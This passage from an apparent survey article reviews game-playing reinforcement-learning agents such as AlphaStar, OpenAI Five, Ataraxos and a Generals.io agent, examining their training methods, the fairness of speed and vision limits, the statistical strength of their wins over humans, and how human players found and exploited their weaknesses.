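To find out how easily chance could have produced this lead, they built 20,000 alternative records by drawing 62 days at random from the 62-day period, with repeats allowed. They recomputed everyone's rating for each record. The table shows how often another player equalled or overtook the agent:

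| K | All other players | Players with at least 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 6% | 3% |
| 40 | 25% | 11% |

They also recomputed OpenSkill ratings, again from a common starting point. Across three settings, the chance that one of the 571 players with at least 100 games was as strong as the agent ranged from 0.7% to 2.3%.

Straka and colleagues conclude that the agent was the strongest player with over 95% confidence in five of six analyses. That count compares the agent with frequent players, a group they defined after the fact. Among all players, the Elo analysis meets the 95% standard only with K = 10. In the OpenSkill analysis, the probability that the agent was strongest fell to between 65% and 72% when the researchers let rating uncertainty grow while players were inactive, using a rule they inferred from the site's behavior. The agent still came first in every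 version, so its position is more certain than these probabilities suggest. The long record against Mithraaaa is better evidence of the agent's strength because it doesn't rely on a rating model.

### Why plain self-play need not cycle

In rock-paper-scissors, plain self-play goes in circles if each new policy is a complete best response to the last. Smaller updates alone do not solve the problem. Rudolph and colleagues explain how magnetic mirror descent, a learning rule from 2023, does so by combining small updates with a pull towards a fixed policy. At each step, it chooses the policy π that maximises

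(average value of π's actions) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t)

where π_t is the current policy and ρ is the fixed one, often a uniform random choice. KL is the same measure of drift as in AlphaStar's imitation penalty. The setting α controls the pull towards ρ, and a smaller η makes the update smaller.

The player from the earlier example, who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, now trains against a copy of itself. Against this copy, paper scores 0.25, rock 0 and scissors −0.25. With η = 1 and no pull towards ρ, one update gives 49% rock, 32% paper and 19% scissors. Exploitability rises from 0.25 to 0.30 because the probability of scissors falls more than that of rock. With α = 0.5 and a uniform ρ, the same update gives 44% rock, 33% paper and 23% scissors, and exploitability falls to 0.20.

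PPO's entropy bonus and clipping have effects similar to those of the regularization in magnetic mirror descent. Straka relied on this similarity when he dropped the opponent pool. But the convergence proof for magnetic mirror descent doesn't apply to a large network trained with PPO, so the argument needs experimental support.

In 7,000 training runs by Rudolph and colleagues, game-theoretic methods did not outperform PPO and two similar algorithms. The five games had between 6 million and 27 million distinct situations for the players. The researchers tried each of the seven algorithms with 50 randomly chosen combinations of settings per game, then ran the five best combinations ten more times each so that a lucky first run could not decide the result. Neural fictitious self-play matched or approached the simpler algorithms in a few cases. PSRO mostly did poorly but sometimes found an equilibrium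 in one of the games.

The comparison may be biased, because the researchers expected the simpler methods to win and started those methods' entropy settings from a value that had worked in earlier research. They published all the runs and asked readers to examine their tuning closely. Training also stopped after 10 million steps, when exploitability was apparently still falling for all the methods, so a slower one might have caught up.

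### Stratego

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) applied the same ideas to Stratego, a turn-based board game. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, and a piece's type stays hidden until the piece fights. The agent, Ataraxos, learned from self-play without human games. Training cost less than $8,000.

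Ataraxos started with large updates and a strong pull towards random moves, then reduced both, with the strength of the pull, α, falling from 0.05 to about 0.002. When the researchers reduced α too quickly, the agent improved fast at first, then became too predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit. The exact schedule may matter less in Generals.io, where Straka and colleagues got similar results from three schedules for the entropy bonus and the size of updates.

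To look for cycles, Sokota and colleagues played 22 saved versions of Ataraxos against one another, with at least 2,000 games per pair. Later versions generally beat earlier ones. These results are more direct evidence against forgetting than an Elo curve, which can hide cycles.

Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The games took place over three weeks, and Niemeijer knew that the agent would not adapt to him, so he could study its weaknesses between games. The researchers paid him $100 for each win.

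Unlike the Generals.io agent, Ataraxos used search during play. Before each move, it predicted the opponent's hidden pieces, played out 1,000 possible continuations and adjusted its policy for that position. This added 123 Elo. Without search, the network won 50-game series against three leading players in Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per side, though it beat Niemeijer only narrowly, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws.

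Search also exposes a risk of learning only from self-play. When Sokota and colleagues removed the search's penalty for departing from the trained policy, Ataraxos fell to 1,733 Elo, below the 2,095 it reached without search. They attribute this to the search using Ataraxos's own network to simulate the opponent and finding moves that worked only against that network's peculiarities.

### The remaining case for leagues

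Generals.io has one kind of soldier and a few hundred legal moves per turn, while StarCraft II has many kinds of units and buildings, which players combine into very different strategies. A Generals.io agent doesn't have to deal with aircraft or build detectors, so it probably has fewer separate counters to learn and retain. The amount of training alone doesn't explain the difference, since each of AlphaStar's main agents learned from about 190 billion steps, more than twice as many as the Generals.io agent, though a step is not the same in the two games.

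Learning from scratch may also be harder in StarCraft II. Moving the generals closer together gives an untrained agent wins to learn from, but placing two StarCraft bases side by side would mostly teach early attacks, not how to build an air force. Both successful self-play agents had very fast simulators, and Sokota and colleagues limit their broader claim to problems where a fast, accurate simulator can be built.

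Ladder results may also miss much of what a league adds. In AlphaStar's tests, plain self-play produced an agent that was rated almost as high as one whose training included past opponents, but was weaker against its own earlier versions. Neither the Generals.io paper nor its supplement reports a test against a program trained to exploit the final agent.

Nobody has trained a league for Generals.io with the same network and amount of compute, so it is unknown whether one would produce a stronger or more robust agent. Zero v3 used a small pool, but it had a different network and far less experience, so its results don't resolve this uncertainty. A university laboratory could run the experiment, since the final agent took 672 GPU-hours to train and a league of twelve would take about 8,000. A fair comparison would also give plain self-play the full 8,000 hours and then train new exploiters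 against the agents from both methods. Team games would need separate tests because the agent never trained for them.

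## Results against top human players

In Generals.io, each side can make only one move per half-second turn, so a program gains little from quick reflexes. StarCraft II and Dota 2 have no such limit. A program that reads the game state directly and never misclicks could beat a professional without choosing better strategies. A win is therefore better evidence of strategic skill when the program's speed and view of the game are restricted.

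### Ten wins in December 2018

DeepMind first tested AlphaStar against professionals in private. The program won 5–0 against Dario "TLO" Wünsch on 12 December 2018 and, after another week of training, 5–0 against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz on 19 December. DeepMind announced the results the following January in *AlphaStar* (2019), ranking MaNa among the ten strongest Protoss players.

All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on a single map, the only conditions the agents had trained for. MaNa specialises in Protoss, but TLO normally plays Zerg. DeepMind rated TLO's Protoss play at Grandmaster level, the highest of StarCraft II's seven leagues, so he was still a very strong opponent, though not a professional at his best.

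The players faced an early version of AlphaStar, whose league had run for 14 days. DeepMind drew the agents from the league's equilibrium mixture without repeats, so they met a different agent in every game. A weakness MaNa noticed in one agent might not exist in the next. Afterwards he said he had realised how much his play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

### The dispute over speed

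DeepMind argued that AlphaStar won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Its agents averaged 277 actions per minute (APM) in these matches, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react.

These averages are misleading because StarCraft players press many keys that hardly affect the game. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was so high because he used rapid-fire hotkeys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

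*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examines what each player was doing when it acted fastest. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar peaked at 495 actions per minute over five seconds, and MaNa at 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game, while switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, while steering its army into MaNa's base, targeting his most vulnerable units first and using a special ability to lift others off the ground.

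Korzekwa then examined about ten APM peaks in each of MaNa's five games and in each of 15 games between professionals. Professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but typically peaked at 200 to 350 in combat. Higher combat figures tended to include repeated clicks and orders to buildings, and he could not confidently credit anyone with more than about 450 APM of real fighting. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat 14 times, and sustained more than 500 for over five seconds six times. Its lowest combat peak across its five wins was just under 500, while one professional won a game with a combat peak of 215.

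He concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match and that it had probably won through speed, though he thought this was harder to establish than many of DeepMind's critics did. His sample was small and he judged the actions by eye, but the gap in combat speed is wide enough to undermine DeepMind's argument based on averages. His analysis doesn't show how a slower AlphaStar would have done against the same two players.

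Action counts also don't measure accuracy. A person has to move a mouse to the right spot, whereas AlphaStar sent the game exact coordinates and the identity of each unit. It could also see every visible unit on the map at once, while a human player sees one part of the map in detail and uses actions to move the camera. Korzekwa thinks this helped AlphaStar control several groups of units in different places, which it did very effectively against MaNa.

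In reply to the second complaint, DeepMind reported that the agents switched their attention between places about 30 times a minute, roughly as often as the two professionals did. The company also trained a new agent that had to move a camera, and this agent ranked close to one with the full view on DeepMind's internal leaderboard. Neither result shows how well a camera-using agent plays against people. MaNa beat a camera-using prototype in a live game in January, but the prototype had trained for only seven days, so its defeat doesn't isolate the effect of the camera either.

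### Anonymous games on Battle.net

In July 2019, DeepMind and Blizzard, the publisher of StarCraft II, announced that AlphaStar would play on the European section of Battle.net, the game's official online ladder. DeepMind had worked out new terms with Blizzard employees and professional players.

| | December 2018 | Battle.net, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | All three, against all three |
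| Maps | One | Four |
| View | Every visible unit on the map | A movable camera, plus an overview map |
| Speed limit | Looser | 22 actions in any five seconds |
| Opponents | TLO and MaNa | Chosen by the matchmaker |
| Games | 10 | 30 per race for the final agents |

The new speed limit works out at 264 actions a minute, not counting duplicates. StarCraft II's own APM counter uses different rules and showed higher peaks. Vinyals and colleagues compared the agents with their human opponents on that counter:

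| Race | AlphaStar, average | Humans, average | AlphaStar, highest | Humans, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | 755 | 890 |
| Protoss | 205 | 234 | 621 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 259 | 317 | 1,192 | 4,199 |

AlphaStar acted more slowly than the human players on every measure, though the human figures still include empty actions. For example, a Zerg player can hold down a key to turn a whole group of larvae into soldiers, which adds dozens of actions in under a second. AlphaStar's limit applies to the total number of actions over five seconds, not their spacing, so the agent could save its actions for a short burst.

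The agents had two sources of delay. Processing an observation and carrying out the resulting action took about 110 milliseconds. Each agent also decided in advance when to observe the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later. If an attack began halfway through a gap of that length, the agent would respond after about 300 milliseconds. Agents sometimes chose to wait several seconds, and then responded much later.

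The interface still gave AlphaStar facts that people have to infer or remember, such as the armor upgrades of an enemy unit in view and the time until a weapon can fire again. TLO, who advised the project and co-wrote the paper, thought the new conditions were very fair. He described the agent's control as excellent and precise, but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve. He also noticed that it now missed things when he attacked in several places at once.

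The final AlphaStar agents earned ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. All three reached Grandmaster level and ranked above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 players active enough to have a rank on the European server. The top 0.2% is about 180 players, so the results do not place AlphaStar above every human on the ladder. TLO was rated 6,336, and under the rating model he would be a very slight favorite against AlphaStar's Protoss agent.

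Thirty games also leave a rating rather uncertain. Battle.net predicts results from

probability of winning ≈ Φ((r − r_opponent) / 568)

where r is a player's rating and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a lead of 0 into 50% and a lead of 568 points into 84%. Under this model, 30 games against evenly matched opponents determine a rating to within about 250 points either way, with 95% confidence. Games against much weaker or stronger opponents would determine it less well. The 440-point gap between Protoss and Zerg is probably real, while the gaps between Terran and the other two races could be due to chance.

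An advantage of the test was that DeepMind did not hand-pick the opponents. Like most players on the server, they had agreed to take part in the experiment, but AlphaStar used anonymous accounts, so they did not know when they were facing it. In an earlier test of agents from day 27 of training, players recognized AlphaStar after 50 games, and DeepMind stopped the test while the agents' ratings were still rising. For the final agents, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts. This kept people from preparing for AlphaStar, so the ratings reflect how well it does against opponents who treat it as just another player.

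None of those 90 games was a formal match against a world champion. The closest AlphaStar came was in November 2019 at BlizzCon, Blizzard's fan convention, where it won most of a handful of informal games against Joona "Serral" Sotala, the 2018 world champion. They played at a demonstration stand, and Serral reportedly didn't have his own keyboard and mouse. The results suggest that AlphaStar could compete with the very best players under its later limits, but a few games on unfamiliar equipment can't establish that it was better.

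### What the limits cost AlphaStar

Vinyals and colleagues tested the effect of the speed limit by training agents under stricter and looser ones. With the limit used on Battle.net, the agent's Elo rating against a set of test agents was 1,540. Much stricter limits reduced the rating considerably, and, surprisingly, looser limits reduced it too. The researchers suggest that an agent allowed to act faster spends more of its training perfecting its control of individual units and less learning varied strategies.

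This result fits DeepMind's view that AlphaStar did not depend on superhuman speed, but it doesn't settle the argument about the December matches. The training runs were as short as in the league experiments, and an agent that trained for longer might have learned to use the extra actions without neglecting strategy. The test opponents were also programs, and a burst of perfectly aimed orders may gain much more against a person than against an agent that can respond with its own burst.

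A second test used agents trained only to imitate human games. The researchers applied stricter and looser limits to the same trained agent and found that the Battle.net limit did not reduce its chance of winning. Imitation does not train an agent to act much faster than the people it learned from, so this result mainly shows that the limit did not impair ordinary human-like play.

Having to use the camera hurt performance more clearly. An imitation agent that could see the whole map won 96% of its games against the game's "Elite" built-in opponent, while one that had to use the camera won 87%, losing about three times as often. Neither agent had yet been trained with reinforcement learning, which might teach an agent to manage its camera better. In DeepMind's January experiment, which included reinforcement learning, the camera agent nearly caught up with the other one within a week. The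 camera thus made StarCraft II harder for AlphaStar to learn, but seeing the whole map probably accounts for only part of its success against the two professionals.

### OpenAI Five's losses and its win over OG

In early August 2018, OpenAI Five won two of three games against a team of commentators and former professionals whom OpenAI placed in the top 0.05% of players. It lost the third game, for which the audience had deliberately given it a poor set of heroes. Later that month, at The International, Dota 2's world championship, it lost one game to the Brazilian professional team paiN Gaming and another to a team of well-known Chinese players. OpenAI thought the program had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game.

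The opponents at The International were better than those in the earlier games, and the rules were less favorable to the program. In the first match, every hero had its own invulnerable courier to carry items from the base. Professional Dota 2 then gave each team a single courier that the enemy could kill, and OpenAI had switched to this rule only days before the championship. A third party also chose the heroes, so the program could not use its own estimates of which combinations would win.

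On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 team OG by two games to none, becoming the first program to defeat the reigning world champions of an esport. This version had trained far longer than the one that lost in August 2018, and OpenAI put its win rate against the older version at 99.9%.

The match still used a reduced form of Dota 2. Both teams chose from 17 of the 117 heroes then in the game, and neither could use items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts continued to buy OpenAI Five's items and manage its courier. Vinyals and colleagues pointed out these simplifications when they described AlphaStar as the first agent to reach the top league of a widespread professional esport in the unmodified game.

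Seventeen heroes allow almost five million pairs of teams, too many for players to rely on a few memorised openings. But professionals spend years learning how more than a hundred heroes interact, and most of that knowledge was useless against OpenAI Five. To test whether the agent could handle a larger pool, Berner and colleagues ran a short experiment with 80 heroes and found that early training was about 20% slower than with 17. They expected a full run to need roughly that much extra training to reach similar skill, but warned that the difference might grow at higher levels of play.

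OpenAI Five had no camera and received exact data on everything its team could see. Its reaction time was closer to a human's, at 167 to 267 milliseconds depending on when an event occurred between two observations. Berner and colleagues cite a human reaction time of about 250 milliseconds in laboratory tests, and people are probably slower during a game.

Before the August 2018 matches, OpenAI increased the program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds and noticed no change in how it played. OpenAI took this as a sign that teamwork mattered more than reflexes. That seems plausible, because copies of one network control all five heroes and never need to tell one another what they see or intend. People have to coordinate by voice, so the program may have had an advantage that no limit on reaction time would remove. As with AlphaStar, nobody measured these advantages directly by running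 a series of matches against the same professionals and changing the limits from game to game.

### How much a short match can prove

OpenAI Five's match against OG lasted two games. To work out what such a result says, suppose that an agent has the same probability p of winning every game and that one game doesn't affect the next. Its probability of winning n games in a row is

p × p × … × p = p^n

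A one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p that would produce so many wins in a row only 5% of the time:

p^n = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

For two games, the bound is a win rate of 0.224. A program with that win rate against OG would lose more than three-quarters of its games but still win a two-game match 2–0 one time in twenty. The table gives the same bound for longer records, including the Generals.io agent's games against Mithraaaa.

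| Record | Games won | 95% lower bound on the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five against OG, 2–0 | 100% | 22% |
| AlphaStar against MaNa, 5–0 | 100% | 55% |
| AlphaStar against TLO and MaNa, 10–0 | 100% | 74% |
| Generals.io agent against Mithraaaa, 189–67 | 74% | 69% |

The lower bound is the most pessimistic reading of the result, and higher win rates fit it better. A program that wins 90% of its games against OG would win 2–0 in 81% of such matches, and an evenly matched one would do so in 25%, so the result favors the first possibility by about three to one. That is useful evidence, but weaker than the headline "AI beats world champions" suggests. The two losses in August 2018 were equally inconclusive, since by the same calculation they are compatible with a true win rate as high as 78% against those opponents.

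AlphaStar's ten wins are stronger evidence, although they came from ten different agents playing two opponents. The 74% bound applies to the average win rate over those ten pairings, so some of the agents might beat MaNa less often than that.

The assumption that games don't affect one another is also doubtful, because people learn from a defeat while a frozen agent does not. A short match against an unfamiliar program mostly measures how well people do before they have worked out how it plays, and the program's win rate could fall in a longer match. Mithraaaa's long series is therefore more informative, even though its lower bound is below that for AlphaStar's perfect record. For OpenAI Five, most of the evidence comes from its games against the public after the match with OG.

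### Other real-time games

**Capture the Flag.** *Human-level Performance in 3D Multiplayer Games with Population-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) describes agents that play the Capture the Flag mode of Quake III Arena. Two teams of two run through a maze, and each tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base. Players can tag opponents to send them back to their starting point. Unlike AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, the agents saw the game as a first-person image, much as a human player would.

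In a tournament, the agents and 40 people who played such games were placed in random teams, with and against one another. The agents' Elo rating was about 1,600, compared with 1,300 for strong human players and 1,050 for average ones. A 300-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 85%. The agents reacted to an opponent coming into view in about 260 milliseconds, roughly half the time people needed, and their aim was much better. They still outperformed people when their reaction speed and accuracy were reduced to human levels.

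Two professional game testers later practised for 12 hours against a fixed pair of agents and won only 25% of their games. The testers were experienced and could talk to each other, but neither they nor the tournament players were champions. The result supports the paper's modest description, "human-level", better than it would support a claim to have beaten the world's best players.

**Honor of Kings.** The game's publisher, Tencent, built agents that faced stronger opposition. The game resembles Dota 2 but runs on mobile phones and has shorter matches. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reported that Tencent's team of five agents had won 40 of 42 games against professional players. By the method used above, the team's true win rate was at least 86%. The teams chose from 40 heroes, more than twice as many as in OpenAI Five's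 match with OG.

Tencent also let the public play the agents, which won 97.7% of about 642,000 games. In separate work on the one-on-one version of the game, its agents lost four of 2,100 games against strong amateurs. These are among the largest samples of games between people and a real-time agent, and they make luck an implausible explanation for the results. However, neither was a formal match against the reigning champions, and the agents, like OpenAI Five, read the state of the game directly.

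Sony's racing agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, beat champion human drivers. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues described the agent in 2022 in *Outracing Champion Gran Turismo Drivers with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Four copies of it raced four of the best human drivers, including Takuma Miyazono, who had won three world titles in 2020. Each event had three races on different tracks, and cars earned points for their team based on where they finished.

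In July 2021 the human team won by 86 points to 70, even though the agent had set faster times than the drivers when each drove alone. The agent was weaker at overtaking, blocking and avoiding collisions, which racing among other cars requires. The researchers enlarged its network, changed its rewards and trained it against a better mix of opponents. In October it beat the same drivers by 104 points to 52 and came first in all three races.

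The agent could react in under 30 milliseconds, about eight times as fast as a person. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers delayed its reactions by up to 250 milliseconds. It still set faster laps than the best humans, so quick reflexes were not the source of its pace. The agent drove without opponents in these tests, so they don't show whether a slowed agent would have won the team race.

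It also received the exact shape of the track and the positions of nearby cars. Later agents had less of this advantage. In 2024, Vasco, Seno and colleagues trained an agent that drives using the view from the front of the car and data about the car's motion. They reported in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* that it drove faster solo laps than the best human drivers. The following year, *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7* extended the approach to races against other cars. Beating people with roughly the same view they have is a harder test, and it removes one of the main objections to the matches of 2018 and 2019.

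In one-on-one fights in the online game *Blade & Soul*, each player chooses among dozens of skills, many of which can be used only after certain others. Oh, Rho and colleagues used different shaped rewards to train an aggressive, a defensive and a balanced agent, which practised against one another. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the agents won 62% of their games against five professionals, while acting with a delay meant to match human reaction times. This is a modest lead, far from the near-perfect records in *Honor of Kings*.

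Of these agents, only OpenAI Five and Gran Turismo Sophy won an organised match against champions of their game. OpenAI Five won with a reduced set of heroes, and Gran Turismo Sophy won after losing its first attempt. AlphaStar and the agents for *Honor of Kings* and *Blade & Soul* beat professionals, while the Capture the Flag agents beat good but not elite players.

### The proposed League of Legends match

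On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a model his company xAI was developing, play the best human League of Legends team in 2026. League of Legends is a five-a-side game similar to Dota 2. T1, the reigning world champions, accepted at once. Sheep Esports (2025) reported that Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the game's publisher, Riot Games, had offered to discuss the match.

Musk set two conditions for Grok 5, quoted in GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI*. It may see the game only through a camera pointed at the monitor, with no better than normal human eyesight, and it may react and click no faster than a person. The first condition is stricter than anything AlphaStar or OpenAI Five faced, since both received the state of the game as data. The second doesn't specify whether the click limit applies to short bursts or only to the average,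 which people disputed in AlphaStar's case. A program can average fewer clicks than a professional and still act faster than any human in the few seconds that decide a fight.

Musk described Grok 5 as a model that can play any game after reading the instructions, whereas the agents that beat professionals had each trained on an enormous number of matches of a single game. A win for Grok 5 would therefore be stronger evidence of general ability than OpenAI Five's win was, provided that xAI did not train it specially for League of Legends.

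Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, T1's best-known player, said in December 2025 that he believed his team could win. By April he was less sure that the match would happen soon. According to 楊, in *Faker有望對決馬斯克AI！「人類直覺」會是重要武器*, Faker told a Korean television program that the game is complex and that it was unclear when an AI would be ready. He expected a limit on the AI's reaction speed, because human players could rarely land an ability on an opponent that reacts instantly. Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, appeared on the same program and doubted that people could compete without such limits.

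The match schedule depended on Grok 5, whose release kept slipping. Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) gave the first quarter of 2026 as the expected release date. In April, IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* reported that the match still had no confirmed date. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reported that, as of 10 November, Grok 5's predecessor, Grok 4.8, was not yet out, and Musk was predicting that Grok 5 would overtake a rival model within two or three months. That leaves little chance of a match before the end of the year.

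T1 lost its title when the Chinese team Bilibili Gaming beat it 3–1 in the semi-final of the world championship on 9 November (Mein-MMO, *T1 scheitert bei den Worlds 2026, sorgt sogar bei Kommentatoren für Freudentränen*, 2026). Musk may therefore have to challenge a different team if he still wants to play the best human one.

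## Human players who look for weaknesses

Someone who plays the same frozen agent many times may notice a mistake it keeps making and build a strategy to exploit it. The professionals had little time to do this in their short matches.

### MaNa's live win

MaNa lost all five of his games against AlphaStar in December 2018. On 24 January 2019, DeepMind showed recordings of the December matches in a live broadcast, then had him play one more game against an agent he had never played.

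Early in the game, AlphaStar's Oracles, flying units that kill workers quickly, raided MaNa's base and slowed his economy. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on a StarCraft fan site, includes a comment from a viewer who watched the recording and thought AlphaStar had nearly won by this point, with a much higher income and a stronger army.

AlphaStar's army was mostly Stalkers, a basic ranged unit, and MaNa watched it with an invisible scout. He built Immortals, which are tough and especially good against Stalkers, and loaded some into a Warp Prism, a flying transport. He used it to raid AlphaStar's base, pulling out when defenders arrived and coming back later.

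Each time, AlphaStar brought its whole army home. If it had kept some Stalkers at home as guards, the rest could have attacked MaNa while AlphaStar was still ahead. It could also have built a Phoenix, a flying fighter that can shoot down a Warp Prism. Instead, according to a commenter on Korzekwa's article, it followed the transport with three Oracles, which can't hit flying units.

AlphaStar's army kept returning home, which gave MaNa time to build a much larger force of Immortals. When he marched on AlphaStar's second base, its army hesitated, and he won. Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019) reports that he lured the army back with Stalkers instead of Immortals, but describes the same repeated mistake.

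Another viewer in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* argued that AlphaStar's perfect consistency was the problem, because MaNa could count on the same reaction every time and tie up an entire army with a handful of units.

The live agent had to move a camera and had trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that had beaten him. DeepMind also hadn't been able to test it against a professional, according to Engadget's *DeepMind AI AlphaStar goes 10-1 against top 'StarCraft II' pros* (2019).

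Korzekwa suspected that the camera and the short training were mainly to blame. The agent seemed less able than its predecessors to deal with events on opposite sides of the map, and less likely to split its army. The agents that beat TLO had trained for about as long as the live agent, and they lost 94% of their training games against the agents that beat MaNa.

But Korzekwa could not rule out a third explanation, that the December agents had the same kind of flaw and MaNa needed six games to find it. They would have learned to handle such raids only if other agents in the league had tried them. TLO's comments after the broadcast support this explanation. He said that the agents he had seen often pulled back a large part of their army to deal with a small raid. The camera also can't fully explain the loss, because AlphaStar detected the Warp Prism but reacted to it in the wrong way.

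### Why a new agent every game made learning harder

In December, MaNa and TLO faced a different agent in each game. A hypothetical rock-paper-scissors league illustrates how much protection this gives. A third of its agents always play rock, a third always paper and a third always scissors. Anyone who played the same agent repeatedly could beat it in every game after the first. If the organisers draw a new agent at random for each game, however, knowing what the last one played doesn't help. Each agent in the league has the maximum exploitability of 1, but the random draw has an exploitability of zero.

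A StarCraft II game is long enough for a player to learn something about the opponent while playing. In the live game, MaNa could repeat his raid because he was still facing the same agent.

From one December game to the next, MaNa could use only what the agents had in common, and five games gave him little time to learn it. He said afterwards that he had been too defensive in those games. When he saw AlphaStar build many basic army buildings early, he expected an all-out attack and neglected his economy. He didn't realise that AlphaStar always kept its own economy going behind its attacks. In a message quoted by Fortune (2019), TLO defended MaNa's play, saying how difficult it is to face an opponent that plays so differently from a human when you have no experience with it.

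A single network lacks this protection. In the later ladder test, AlphaStar used one network for each race, so a player who recognised it could in principle have studied an opponent that did not change, though DeepMind designed the test to prevent this.

### What the Battle.net games leave open

Vinyals and colleagues designed the Battle.net test to measure AlphaStar's strength under what they call approximately stationary conditions, meaning that its chance of beating a given opponent stays about the same from one game to the next. A rating is easiest to interpret under such conditions. If opponents learned how to beat AlphaStar, its chances would fall during the test, and the rating would depend on when the test stopped. They acknowledge that the test therefore doesn't directly measure how well AlphaStar does against people who play it repeatedly.

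Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* explains how players identified the anonymous accounts used to test the half-trained agents. They noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. In the replays, they saw actions that would be extremely hard for a person to perform. The accounts also never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts skilled players use to select their units. DeepMind ended this phase of testing at 60 games per race. Further games could have tested the agents' robustness against opponents who knew they were playing an AI.

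The final agents won 61 of their 90 games and lost the other 29 to strong players. Those losses don't show whether anyone could have beaten them repeatedly, because DeepMind kept switching accounts and a player who won had no reliable way to find the same agent again.

Players could still study replays, and by September 2019 they had shared dozens from accounts they believed to be AlphaStar's. Korzekwa listed odd mistakes in them. The program trapped itself in its own base with its buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach a single enemy unit, and kept using strategies that were already failing. It lost one game to Lowko, a Dutch player who broadcasts his matches, after flying workers into his base to fight his army. Some of these games probably involved earlier versions, so the final agents may have made fewer such mistakes.

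Dave Churchill, who organises an annual competition for StarCraft programs, called AlphaStar the strongest yet, but told Scientific American that it was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before and not close to the level of a world champion. The published games in which Grandmasters beat it with a Cannon Rush fit his description. Irpan, who writes about machine learning, wrote that observers roughly agreed that AlphaStar had clear gaps in its knowledge of the game but made up for them with very good control of its units.

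Professionals who worked with DeepMind acknowledged that AlphaStar had weaknesses. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, TLO said he had seen it make many mistakes, including blowing up its own units with an area attack. He thought it controlled some units better than a person would and others worse. In comments DeepMind published in October 2019, he praised its judgment of when to fight and when to withdraw. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer said its unusual style made him question how much of the game professionals had really explored. MaNa enjoyed the new version's games but added that "as a pro, I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

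League training had fixed at least one kind of weakness. TLO showed Rock Paper Shotgun a game in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug the gap in a defensive wall of buildings. Oriol Vinyals, the paper's lead author, credited reinforcement learning for this, especially the exploiters, since an exploiter would probably get through any gap.

A professional may notice an agent's mistake in a replay without being able to use it to win games. DeepMind could have tested whether MaNa could exploit such a mistake by telling him which agent he was facing and letting him play 50 games against it with no further training of the agent, but its published tests include no such series.

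### OpenAI invites the public

OpenAI learned early that a program could beat a champion and still have simple weaknesses. In August 2017, its first Dota 2 bot beat Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, one of the game's best-known professionals, in one-on-one play. In this format, each side controls one hero, and the first to kill the other hero twice or destroy a tower wins.

When other people played the bot, some of them beat it with tactics that no one would use against a person. One was to let the bot's creeps, the computer-controlled soldiers that march out from each base, chase the player's hero around the map. The player's own creeps could then advance unopposed, and the bot's tower eventually fell. The bot had trained against copies of itself, which had presumably never tried this.

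From 18 to 21 April 2019, just after OpenAI Five beat OG, OpenAI let anyone challenge the system in an online event called Arena. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five won 7,215 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%, against 3,193 teams, 29 of which won at least once. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, published soon after the event, reports 4,075 wins but the same percentage. The percentage is a share of games, not of players as stated in the headline.

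These players knew they were playing a program and could play it again, unlike AlphaStar's opponents on Battle.net. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the Dota community had worked together to list the program's weaknesses, but that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-written bots.

The list of winners supports him. According to GamesBeat, only 115 players were on a team that beat OpenAI Five in competitive mode. Their average rating was about 6,500, and 63% of them held Immortal, the game's highest rank. If a trick as simple as the one with the creeps had existed, weaker players would probably have copied it.

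Human teams won one game in 173 on average, but the wins were spread unevenly. Only a handful of teams won more than once, and one won ten games. The most persistent player spent nearly 30 hours in Arena, enough for about 40 games of 45 minutes each. A team that played 40 games at the average win rate would probably win none, so luck can't explain ten wins.

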